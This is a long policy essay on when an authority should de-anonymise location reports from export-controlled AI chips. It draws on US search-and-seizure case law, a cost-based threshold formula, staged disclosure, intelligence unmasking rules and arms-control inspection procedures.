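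In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing company refused to let a federal safety inspector into its working area. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that the agency could get one without evidence that the company had broken a rule, by showing that it had chosen the company under a general, neutral inspection plan.

Some businesses get less protection than that. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the inspection because junkyards were "closely regulated", but set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the rules must make inspections certain and regular enough to replace a warrant.

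*Patel* concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck down, by five votes to four, the requirement to show the register on demand, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority did not question the duty to keep a register. Similarly, a law could require a registry of chips without letting every official look up names in it.

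The city had argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards (Constitutional Law Reporter, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*). Unlike those industries, it said, hotels do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections*, 2015). Supporters of chip controls would say that advanced chips do pose such a risk. But the main US controls on AI chips date only from 2022, and a company that runs chips inside the United States usually needs no licence, so it is far from clear that a court would add data centres to the list.

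Lobster boats provide the closest parallel to chips that report. Maine requires boats with federal lobster permits to carry a device that transmits their position whenever they are in the water. Five lobstermen sued. According to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the department conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that their industry was closely regulated. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, then applied the *Burger* conditions and upheld the rule in November 2025. *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025) quotes the court's description of the searches as "non-discretionary across the industry, minimally intrusive". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman who*, 2026),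 which leaves the ruling standing without endorsing it.

Some groups that urged the Supreme Court to take the case thought the ruling went too far. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* argues that *Burger* permits warrantless inspections but not warrantless surveillance. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now impose continuous tracking on any closely regulated industry.

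If courts treated AI chips like lobster boats, BIS could perhaps require every chip to identify itself in its reports, without any suspicion. Anonymous reports that could be opened on weak evidence would then still give operators more privacy than the law required. This seems to be the best argument for a low standard. But the First Circuit accepted the trackers partly because every boat carried one and officials had no choice about whom to track. This reasoning supports making all chips report, whereas an opening singles out one operator. In *Patel*, the Court objected to the ordinance partly because it let police choose which hotels to search and when. An authority also needs operators, and perhaps foreign governments, to accept the scheme, and they would have little reason to if one slow reply could end their anonymity.

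### What an identified chip can expose

Opening a report can reveal which company or ministry had a working chip near a given place on a given day. If the site is secret, that alone may show that it exists. The owner cannot undo the disclosure, and a hostile state that obtained the information could use it to plan espionage or an attack. This is the main reason to require a warrant backed by probable cause.

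*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) supports the idea that location can deserve this much protection. The FBI had used orders under section 2703(d) to obtain 12,898 location points from a robbery suspect's phone, covering 127 days. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records, and that the standard for those orders fell well short of probable cause. But the Court was concerned that months of movements reveal a person's family, political and religious life, which the location of a chip that stays in one rack does not.

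*Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) is a better comparison for a secret industrial site. Dow refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect a 2,000-acre plant in Michigan, so the agency hired a photographer to take pictures from the air. Dow complained that the pictures could expose trade secrets. The Court held, again by five votes to four, that the agency had not needed a warrant. But it added that using highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might require one. A key that can reveal the operator of any chip in the world would seem to fall into that category.

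US law therefore does not clearly require a warrant for an opening, and the case for one depends more on security than on privacy. People usually want two things from a warrant, an independent decision-maker and strong evidence, but the law can require the first without the second. The warrants in *Barlow's* require a judge's approval but no suspicion of the particular company, and section 2703(d) orders require a judge's approval but less than probable cause. An authority could likewise require an independent decision for every opening and still vary the amount of evidence. Even probable cause would not settle how to treat a request that covers many chips, a problem that arose in *Chatrie v. United States* for phones near a crime scene.

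### Weighing a wrong opening against a missed violation

An authority can also derive a threshold from the costs of its mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the operator behind a report is in violation, $C_w$ the cost of wrongly opening a compliant operator's report, and $C_m$ the cost of missing a violation. If the authority opens the report, the expected cost of a mistake is $(1-p)\,C_w$. If it refuses, the expected cost is $p\,C_m$. Opening is better when

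$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_w, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}.$$

If a missed violation does four times as much harm as a wrong opening, the authority should open a report when the probability of a violation exceeds $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. Suppose the check has a 1% false-alarm rate, so that 8% of its flags are right. If a wrong opening counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.92 for opening a flagged report and 0.32 for refusing, so the authority should refuse. With a 0.01% false-alarm rate, 90% of flags are right on the first day. The expected harm is then 0.1 for opening and 3.6 for refusing, so the authority should open the report.

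| Cost of a missed violation, relative to a wrong opening | Threshold | Open on an 8% flag? | Open on a 90% flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 91% | No | No |
| The same | 50% | No | Yes |
| 4 times as much | 20% | No | Yes |
| 12 times as much | 7.7% | Yes | Yes |

The first row uses the ratio from the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. That ratio is too strict for an opening, because an opening leads to an investigation, not a prison sentence. The last row shows how much someone would have to fear smuggling to justify an opening based on a single slow reply.

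Nobody has measured these costs for AI chips, so the 4-to-1 ratio is only an illustration. It probably also overstates what an opening achieves, because BIS may learn the name behind a chip in Shenzhen and still be unable to recover the chip or stop its use. If an opening ends the violation only a quarter of the time, the gain from a correct opening is $C_m/4$, and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. Identifying a seller who would have diverted more chips would lower the threshold again.

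For slow replies, the authority's option to wait matters more than any of this. A diverted chip in the running example collects five flags in about six days, while only 12 of 999,000 compliant chips collect five in a month. If a diverted chip is useful for three years and does harm at a steady rate, a six-day delay allows about 0.5% of the harm. With the 4-to-1 ratio, that delay does about 0.02 units of harm, which puts the threshold for opening immediately at about 98%. The authority should therefore wait a few days even on a 90% flag, unless something suggests urgency. Stored reports do not disappear if the smuggler switches the chip off, so the authority could still open an old one. But if a tip indicates that a truck will leave with 2,000 chips tonight, waiting could do nearly as much harm as refusing the opening.

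The requester should not choose the ratio. An enforcement agency gets the blame for a missed smuggler, while the operator bears most of the harm from a wrong opening, so an agency left to itself would tend to set the threshold too low. Whoever sets the ratio should publish it so that operators can compare it with the authority's record of correct and mistaken openings.

### Why courts avoid percentages

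In *Pringle*, the Supreme Court called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Federal judges still gave percentages when the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed them in the early 1980s, averaging roughly 45% for probable cause and 30% for reasonable suspicion. But their answers varied widely, which is one reason not to write a number into the law.

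Another reason is that a number can hide a bad assumption. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a Los Angeles prosecutor gave the jury made-up probabilities for features such as a yellow car, a man with a moustache and a woman with a blonde ponytail. The prosecutor multiplied them together and claimed that only one couple in 12 million would match. California's highest court overturned the conviction because nobody had shown that the probabilities were correct or that the features were independent of each other. A regulator who multiplied the probabilities of five slow replies during one network fault would also be treating related events as independent.

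Under a numerical threshold, the authority judges an operator by the group its chip belongs to. If 90% of flagged chips are diverted, an operator whose chip is flagged can fairly ask what the authority knows about that particular chip. The probability also changes with the comparison group, such as all chips or only those sold through small resellers.

However, an opening authority is in a better position to use numbers than a judge with a single car and three suspects. It would see thousands of similar flags from a device with a measurable error rate. *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which is closer to that situation, concerned a drug-sniffing dog that had twice alerted to the same truck when the truck contained none of the drugs the dog was trained to detect. The Supreme Court unanimously found probable cause for the first search because the dog had performed well in controlled training. The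 Court refused to require a full record of the dog's alerts in the field, but said that a defendant must have the chance to challenge the evidence of reliability.

A sensible compromise would be to set a numerical standard for the location check and a verbal standard for the file as a whole. The authority could refuse to consider flags from a check whose measured false-alarm rate is above a published limit. It would then apply a standard such as probable cause to the whole file, which might include tips and shipping papers that nobody can sensibly turn into percentages. The cost formula would still help identify decisions that imply an absurd view of the costs.

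### Revealing a little at a time

So far the choice has been between revealing everything and revealing nothing. Section 2703 suggests another approach, since police can get a name with a subpoena but need a warrant for the contents of recent emails. An opening could similarly go in four steps.

The first step is to ask the chip to report again. The regulator could do this over the connection on which the chip replied, or publish the tokens of the chips it wants to hear from. It should also ask some unflagged chips at random, so that a request alone does not tell a smuggler that a chip was flagged. The value of a second report depends on why the first one was slow. In the running example, 900 diverted and 9,990 compliant chips are flagged on the first day. If errors are independent, a second check would flag 810 of the diverted chips and about 100 of the compliant ones, so 89% of the chips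 flagged twice would be diverted. If half of the flagged compliant chips have a lasting cause of delay, such as a distant headquarters, the second check would flag about 5,000 compliant chips, and only 14% of the chips flagged twice would be diverted.

The second step is to reveal only the country where the chip is licensed to be. Each chip would include its approved country, operator and identity in its report, encrypted so that each needs a different key to decrypt. The body that registers the chip would sign all three encrypted values in advance, so the zero-knowledge proof could show that the chip had not altered them. A chip lawfully transferred to another operator or country would need a new signature.

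If the regulator knows which country a chip is licensed for, it can check whether the chip is still there. A chip approved only for Malaysia has clearly left if it replies quickly to a server in Frankfurt. The regulator couldn't detect this from a fully anonymous report. The regulator can also use the country to choose servers for another timing check. But if only one registered company operates in a country, naming the country identifies the company. The scheme would have to merge small countries into regions until each region had enough operators, perhaps ten.

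The third step reveals the operator but not the chip. The operator can then look for a fault and have each chip at the site sign a fresh number in front of an inspector, which may settle the matter without identifying the sender. The harm to a compliant operator depends on who it is. A large cloud company with a well-known data centre in Johor would lose little, while a defence ministry could lose a great deal. The authority does not know beforehand which kind it will find. The authority could ask sensitive operators to register in advance and include an encrypted warning in their reports, which it would check in private before revealing the name. But operators would then have a reason to call themselves sensitive, so someone would have to check those claims.

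The last step identifies the chip. This reveals its registry entry and approved site, and may let the authority trace its other reports. Investigators need the chip's identity to show which chip left an order or to prosecute someone.

The table below applies the cost formula to each step. It counts a missed violation as 4 units and assumes that a wrongful opening is worse the more it reveals. The costs are illustrative.

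| Step | Assumed cost of a wrong step | Threshold | Legal standard that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for another report | 0.04 | 1% | Relevance |
| Reveal the country | 0.25 | 6% | Relevance, with an independent check |
| Reveal the operator | 1 | 20% | Specific and articulable facts |
| Reveal the chip | 4 | 50% | Probable cause |

On these figures, an 8% flag would justify asking for another report and perhaps revealing the country, while a 47% flag would justify revealing the operator's name. Revealing the chip would need something like a 90% flag or a seized chip from the same order. If there is time, the authority should still collect more reports before the later steps, for the same reason it should usually wait before a full opening.

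Going step by step takes time and makes each report larger, and a requester who gets one step may come to expect the next. The French system illustrates the last problem. It has had three stages since 2010, but in 2026 the Conseil d'État found that Arcom could still make the third link without outside permission. Encryption could enforce the steps better than a decree if different bodies held the keys for the country, the operator and the chip, since a single body with all three could skip straight to the chip.

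The law should also let an authority skip steps. According to the Conseil d'État's account of the EU judgment, officials may act before the outside check in duly justified emergencies. An authority might likewise act before the check when a shipment is about to leave. It might also go straight to the operator's name when reports signed with the same key come from Johor and Frankfurt within ten minutes, because another report from a copied key would reveal little about who copied it.

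## Who may request an opening and what the request must show

An export-control agency, a prosecutor and an intelligence service could bring the same evidence to an opening authority but use the operator's name very differently. The agency might suspend a licence, the prosecutor might bring charges, and the intelligence service might use it to choose a target for spying unrelated to chip rules.

### Government agencies

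BIS has the strongest case for being allowed to request openings. It issues the licences, so it can tell whether a chip near Shanghai breaks one, and most suspected diversions call for an inspection or a letter to the buyer rather than a trial. But BIS could also use the names for other purposes. If an opening revealed a large undeclared cluster, officials might hold it against the company's next licence application, even if the location check that prompted the request was wrong. The rules should therefore let BIS use a name only to investigate the violation in the request.

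Prosecutors must defend their evidence in court and give the defendant anything that helps the defence, so they have reason to keep honest records. However, most anomalies will never lead to charges. If only prosecutors could request an opening, BIS would be tempted to start criminal cases just to get a name.

An intelligence service may have the best leads, but it has the weakest case for receiving names because outsiders cannot check how it uses them. Giving it names would also confirm the fear of tracking that led China's regulator to summon Nvidia over the H20. The service could instead pass its lead to BIS, with an account of the source, and BIS could make the request, though BIS would then have to vouch for evidence it did not collect.

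Foreign police could ask through ordinary criminal cooperation. If thieves took 500 chips from a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian police could use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which countries gather evidence for each other. A US prosecutor would then put the request to the authority under the same standard as a domestic one. (A treaty party that accuses another state needs different rules, because no ordinary court has power over both.)

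A registry in Europe would face a similar rule for requests from abroad. EU law recognises a foreign authority's demand for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as one of these treaties, though Dechert's *Disclosing Personal Data to Non-EU Authorities* (2024) notes that an organisation can sometimes respond without one. Because the rule covers personal data, it would protect a named contact in the registry more clearly than a company.

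### The chipmaker as first judge

Some supporters of the Chip Security Act would rather keep location data away from the government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill against its critics, explains that companies would receive the data and notify the authorities only if they obtained "credible evidence of diversion or tampering". Agencies would have no real-time feed. The chipmaker would see identified reports, while the government would see only the cases that the chipmaker selected.

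This arrangement limits government surveillance, and a chipmaker can recognise its own firmware updates better than BIS can. But it makes a company the first judge of its own customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. The Fund uses the quotation to explain why the industry opposes the bill, but the same motive is a reason not to let companies decide which evidence is credible. Elsewhere, the Fund describes companies as notifying the government only after "confirming a diversion", which is a much higher bar than credible evidence.

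Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, show why that wording matters. Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, although Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia would have had nothing to report under a rule that covered only confirmed diversions, but a blocked inspection might qualify if credible evidence were enough.

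Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denied sharing sensitive company information with her. None of this shows that Nvidia hid a diversion, but outsiders have trouble checking whether it did. Huang says Nvidia did not know, and a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

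A chipmaker also has power over customers that an agency lacks. According to a report by The Information, summarised by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, Nvidia now demands cloud companies' customer lists before it allocates chips to them, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late. A cloud company waiting for its next allocation would find it hard to contest an accusation from Nvidia. Stanciuc notes that Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Huang. This gives the post some independence but keeps the decision inside the company.

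A chipmaker should therefore be required to record failed checks and blocked inspections and send the records to BIS, but should have no right to open reports. One exception seems reasonable when a manufacturing error gives two chips the same key, because the chipmaker needs their identities to fix the fault.

### Cloud customers and accused operators

Customers who rent chips should not be able to request openings. A customer may want proof that its work runs in the country its contract promises, but it already knows the cloud provider's name, so it can demand an ordinary, identified attestation under the contract. If customers could request openings, a competitor could rent a few chips for an hour and ask who else was running hardware nearby. Customers who suspect diversion can send a tip like anyone else.

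A suspected operator should not need an opening to prove that a flagged report did not come from its chips, because each of its registered chips can produce a denial proof for that report. The authority must compare the number of proofs with the number of chips registered to the operator. Otherwise, an operator with 4,000 chips could supply 3,999 denials and leave out the chip that produced the report.

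Even voluntary denials can expose another operator. If a report must have come from one of ten operators in a region and nine publicly clear themselves, everyone knows the tenth sent it. An operator that refuses to take part for security reasons would also look guilty. The authority should therefore receive denials in private and not treat a refusal as evidence.

An operator that proves it holds a chip should also be able to obtain the reports that were signed with the chip's key, so that it can check whether the key has been copied.

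### What a request should contain

A sound request would let someone with no prior knowledge of the case decide it from the file. The table shows what BIS might write about a chip that replied slowly for a month, in a system where reports carry a monthly token.

| Item | Entry in an imaginary request |
|---|---|
| Exact report | One report that the Johor timing server received on March 18, identified by its digital fingerprint |
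| Suspected violation | Someone moved a chip from Malaysia to China without a licence |
| Evidence and source | Slow replies on 19 of 30 days, recorded by BIS servers; freight papers from a driver who hopes for a reward |
| Less intrusive steps tried | Checked for network outages, timed the chip from another network, and revealed its approved country, Malaysia |
| Intended use | Ask the operator to account for the chip; no use in other licensing decisions |
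| Recipients | Two named BIS agents |
| Expiry date | Approval ends after 14 days; BIS deletes the name after 90 days if it has found no violation |

The fingerprint is a short value that anyone can compute from the report and that changes if the report is altered. Whoever holds the opening secret can compute it before decrypting and refuse if it does not match the approved request. The requester should also swear to the request's contents and include facts that point towards innocence, such as a recent repair at the data centre.

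US wiretap law similarly requires an application to explain whether investigators have tried less intrusive methods and failed, or why those methods would probably fail or be too dangerous. BIS should have the same option of explaining why it has not tried such methods, because questioning a smuggler could prompt the smuggler to move the remaining chips.

Federal agents usually have to carry out a search warrant within 14 days, partly because the evidence may move. Stored reports don't move, but without a deadline an agency could collect approvals and use them when a name became useful for some other reason, perhaps even after engineers had found that the timing server was faulty.

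### Why the requester should not decide

In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the state's attorney general led a murder investigation and also signed the warrant to search the suspect's car. The Supreme Court held the warrant invalid because the chief investigator was not a neutral judge of the evidence. Even an honest agent who has spent months on a smuggling case will tend to read a slow reply as confirmation. A decision-maker new to the file is more likely to ask whether a cable fault caused the delay.

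The people who decide whether to grant a request can have their own reasons to approve it. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an arrangement in which a justice of the peace earned $5 for each warrant issued and nothing for each one refused. A company or law firm that holds part of an opening secret should therefore receive the same fee whether or not it opens a report.

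Separation takes time, and a judge may know little about network delays. The authority could employ an engineer who answers to the judge and not to BIS.

### How US agencies reveal masked names

Each year, US intelligence agencies already handle thousands of requests to reveal hidden names. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreigners' communications under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and many of them mention Americans. In its reports, the NSA usually replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. company". Officials who read a report can ask the NSA to unmask the name. These rules also protect some companies, because the legal term "U.S. person" includes certain corporations.

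*Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports*, a policy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, covers all the intelligence agencies. Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies may request the identity of a U.S. person in a report. The agency that issued the report must record who is asking, which report contains the name, who will receive it, and a "fact-based justification" of why each recipient needs it for official duties. Only the agency's head, or someone the head authorises in writing, may approve the request. If another agency supplied the information, that agency must also agree. The files, including a record of who approved or refused the request, must be kept for at least five years.

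The NSA also requires the recipient to need the name, for example to understand the intelligence. Nobody has to suspect the American of anything, since the name may belong to the victim of a planned attack. A chip authority should therefore copy the NSA's record-keeping but not its standard for releasing names.

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
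|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received, all agencies | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved, at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 333 | 381 |
| Pending at year's end | 431 | 184 | 174 |
| Names the NSA unmasked in section 702 reports | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

Agencies approved about 98% of the requests they approved or denied in 2025. The request totals for that year omit one agency. The high approval rate could mean that approvers rarely resist or that officials seldom send weak requests. Approvers may also have informally discouraged some of the requests that were withdrawn. An inspector for a chip scheme could learn more by submitting a few deliberately weak requests and counting how many the authority approves.

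The number of names rose by 90% between 2024 and 2025, while requests rose by 12%. ODNI attributes the jump in names to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. Because one request can cover many names, a chip authority should publish separate counts of requests, reports opened and operators named.

Between a presidential election and the inauguration, the policy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) adds safeguards for requests that concern the incoming president's transition team. The agency's top lawyer must agree to the request, and congressional intelligence leaders must be told of the approval within 14 days. A chip authority could similarly require a second signature before unmasking a defence ministry. ODNI says its policies are under review, so these rules may change.

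### Concordium's identity disclosure process

On Concordium, a public blockchain (a shared ledger of transactions), a court decides whether a user may be identified. Users trade under account numbers, but each must first prove their identity to a private company called an identity provider. The provider keeps their details but does not know which accounts are theirs. Each account carries an encrypted identifier, and three "privacy guardians", typically law firms, hold shares of the key. Any two of them can decrypt the identifier together.

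An investigation of an account goes as follows, according to Concordium:

1. The investigating body, called the Authority, obtains a court order in the guardians' jurisdiction.
2. It sends the guardians the order and the account's encrypted identifier.
3. Each guardian decrypts its share and returns the result.
4. With two results, the Authority reconstructs the identifier.
5. It takes the identifier to the identity provider, which returns the person's record. If the provider is in another country, the Authority needs a court order there too.

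For chips, the guardians would hold the opening secret and the identity provider would keep the registry, so a thief who broke into only one of them could not connect a report to an operator. The guardians check that an order exists but are not asked to reweigh the evidence, so in practice only the court judges it.

An investigation can also start from a person. The Authority then sends that person's details, with a court order, to every identity provider, so even providers with no record of the person learn that the person is under investigation. If several countries kept chip registries, checking a tip about one company could spread the accusation in the same way. A single registry would avoid this but would be a more valuable target for hackers.

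Concordium's documents differ on what starts the process. *When the System Is Asked to Open* requires a Swiss court order, so a request from a government, regulator or intelligence agency alone is not enough. The older *Disclosing an identity* also accepts a warrant "or similar instrument", but limits disclosure to what the order covers. A chip scheme would have to define in its founding law what can start the process. If all the guardians answered to one country's courts, the two-of-three rule would protect operators from a dishonest law firm but not from a government that changed the law.

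### Emergency openings

A truck carrying suspect chips may leave before a judge has read the case file. US laws allow emergency surveillance in some such cases but differ on what must happen afterwards.

Under the federal wiretap statute, a specially designated officer may start listening without an order when there is, for example, an immediate danger of death or a conspiracy that threatens national security. The officer may do so only if there is too little time to get an order first and there are grounds on which a judge could grant one. The officer must apply for an order within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the wiretap must stop, the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained, and the person named in the application receives notice. For an emergency foreign intelligence wiretap under FISA, the attorney general must tell a judge when authorizing it and apply for an order within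 seven days. If the judge refuses, the government generally cannot use what it learned about Americans unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the attorney general approves its use.

Other rules are looser. A phone or internet company may voluntarily give police a customer's details if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and no judge has to approve this later. The unmasking policy lets an agency release a name immediately based on an oral explanation. The requester must then supply a written justification within five business days, but the policy sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

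The definition of an emergency matters as much as the deadline. The Intercept's *Disseminating the Identity of a U.S. Person When an Imminent Threat Exists* (2018) reproduces NSA guidance from 2005 that defined an imminent threat as one within 24 hours. The current policy also allows immediate release whenever delay "could negatively impact intelligence activities", a standard that almost any request could meet.

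A narrow version of the wiretap rule seems best for chips. A senior official outside the investigation could approve opening one report if the chips would probably be out of reach within 24 hours. The requester would then have to send the full request to the usual decider within 48 hours. The official should reveal only the operator's name unless agents need to know which chip it is.

If the authority refuses to approve an emergency opening after the fact, the consequences need to be heavier than for a wiretap, because an opening is over in seconds and nobody can make an agent forget a name. The requester should have to delete the name and drop any lead that came from it. But a ban on using the evidence in court has little effect if BIS never planned to go to court, so the authority could also suspend an office's emergency power after, say, two refusals in a year.

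Emergency requests may be rare if ordinary approval is quick. Since 2024, FBI staff have needed a lawyer's approval before using a tool that runs many searches of section 702 data at once, except in emergencies. In the year to November 2025, they ran 3,486 approved searches with it and never used the emergency exception, according to ODNI. But those lawyers work for the FBI, and an outside judge would probably take longer.

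The key holders must also be available at night. If each of three holders has a 90% chance of answering, independently of the others, at least two will answer about 97% of the time. A scheme that needed all three would fail in about 27% of emergencies.

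## Challenges between states under a treaty

No court can issue a search warrant when one government accuses another of breaking a treaty, so arms-control treaties let a council of member states or an international inspectorate decide whether to send inspectors. A treaty limiting AI would need similar rules for cases where one government believes that an anonymous report came from a cluster of chips that another government never declared.

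### Two opposite voting rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. Its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article sets out the procedure. The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern. The Director-General, who heads the inspectorate, checks that the request is complete and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors' planned arrival. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither of the two states involved may vote, and members may block a request only if they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

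The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) uses the opposite rule. If a state suspects a secret nuclear explosion, inspectors go only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote in favour within 96 hours of the request. The accused state has 72 hours to explain the event after the Director-General asks it to. Again, neither state may vote.

The difference matters most when many members abstain. Suppose about 40% of a council supports an inspection, 30% opposes it and 30% abstains. Under the chemical rule ("go unless blocked"), the inspection goes ahead because only 12 of the 41 members vote to stop it, far short of the 31 needed. Under the test-ban rule ("stop unless approved"), it fails because only 20 of the 51 members vote for it, and 30 are needed. Under that rule, 22 abstentions are enough to stop an inspection even if nobody votes against it.

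The test-ban treaty reverses its voting rule once an inspection has begun. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it within 72 hours of receiving that report. Drilling, however, requires a majority vote in favour. The treaty's negotiators seem to have matched each default to how intrusive the next step is, which would also be a sensible approach to chip reports.

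### How each treaty treats weak evidence

A state with thin evidence would usually still get a chemical inspection, because thin evidence does not make a request frivolous. To get a test-ban inspection, it would have to persuade 30 governments that may also have heard the accused state's explanation.

The two treaties also differ in what intelligence a state may rely on. A request under the test-ban treaty must be based on data from the treaty's sensor network, technical information the state gathered itself (from satellites, for instance) in a manner consistent with international law, or both. A spy's account is not on that list, although a government could use it to decide where to point its satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls for "all appropriate information" and sets no such limit on its source.

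The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can make a "special inspection" without an accusation from another state. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the 1972 model for the IAEA's agreements with states, allows one if the agency judges that the state's information and explanations, together with routine inspections, are not adequate for it to do its job. This threshold is low because the agency does not need evidence of a violation. But it must consult the state at once, and it gets access to additional places only "in agreement with the State".

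If the state refuses access, the IAEA cannot force entry, but its Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay, even while the dispute is unresolved. After giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, the Board can also declare that the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, and can report this to the UN Security Council.

The Additional Protocol, a 1997 addition to these agreements, gives inspectors a milder power called complementary access. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' written notice with their reasons, or two hours if already visiting the site. If the visit is meant to resolve a question or inconsistency, the state gets a chance to clear it up before the agency asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. The agency may not draw any conclusion until the state has had that chance. According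 to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), 144 states had a protocol in force at the end of 2025. Malaysia, a common stop on chip-smuggling routes, signed one in 2005 but had not brought it into force.

| | Who starts it | Chance to explain | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Another member state | Separate procedure, up to 10 days, which the challenger may skip | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote against |
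| Test-ban inspection | Another member state | 72 hours, before the vote | Stops unless 30 of 51 vote in favour |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | Immediate consultation | The state agrees, or the Board calls on it to act |
| IAEA complementary access | The agency | Usually before the request for access | The agency, within limits the state has accepted |

### Penalties for abusive requests

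The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both let their executive councils penalize states that abuse the right to request an inspection. The chemical weapons council can consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost of the inspection. If the test-ban council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the state for the inspectorate's preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and suspend its right to serve on the council.

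Neither treaty punishes a state merely because an inspection it requested finds nothing. If states expected such a penalty, they would request inspections only when they were almost certain of a violation, and they can rarely be that certain before inspectors have looked.

Nobody knows whether these penalties would deter abuse, because no council has ever had reason to impose one. For chips, charging for costs would achieve very little, since a computer can open a report in less than a second, and losing the right to make requests for a year would matter more.

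### Why states have hardly used the strongest powers

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test-ban treaty's inspection rules remain untested because the treaty has not entered into force, as several required states have not ratified it. The IAEA has tried special inspections in two well-known cases, with opposite results.

In 1992 the Romanian government invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect after discovering that the previous regime, which fell in 1989, had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. The inspection went smoothly because the new government had no reason to protect its predecessor.

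North Korea seriously tested the agency's power to carry out special inspections. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency then asked to visit two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea replied that the sites were military. In February 1993 the Board looked at American satellite photographs of the sites and called on North Korea to allow the inspection. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and the special inspection never took place.

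The evidence against North Korea was good and included the IAEA's own laboratory results, but the agency could not impose consequences strong enough to deter refusal. The episode did lead to broader powers elsewhere. The IAEA attributes its 1990s reforms to this case and to the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had gone on despite a full safeguards agreement.

It is harder to establish why states have not used chemical challenges, because governments rarely explain inaction. A challenger may have to reveal how it learned of the site. The accused state might clean up before inspectors get inside, and a clean report would then help a violator. The accused state can also retaliate with its own challenge. Private talks and voluntary visits can settle some doubts without a public accusation. The IAEA uses complementary access regularly, probably because no government has to accuse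 another and a visit does not imply that anyone has cheated.

If this explanation is right, a chip treaty that relied only on formal accusations would probably produce very few of them. The treaty would also need a routine check that takes little effort and that an innocent state could safely accept.

### What AI treaty drafts propose

The most detailed draft treaties come from people who want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, published one in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building superintelligence with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, so the agreement has to bind everyone.

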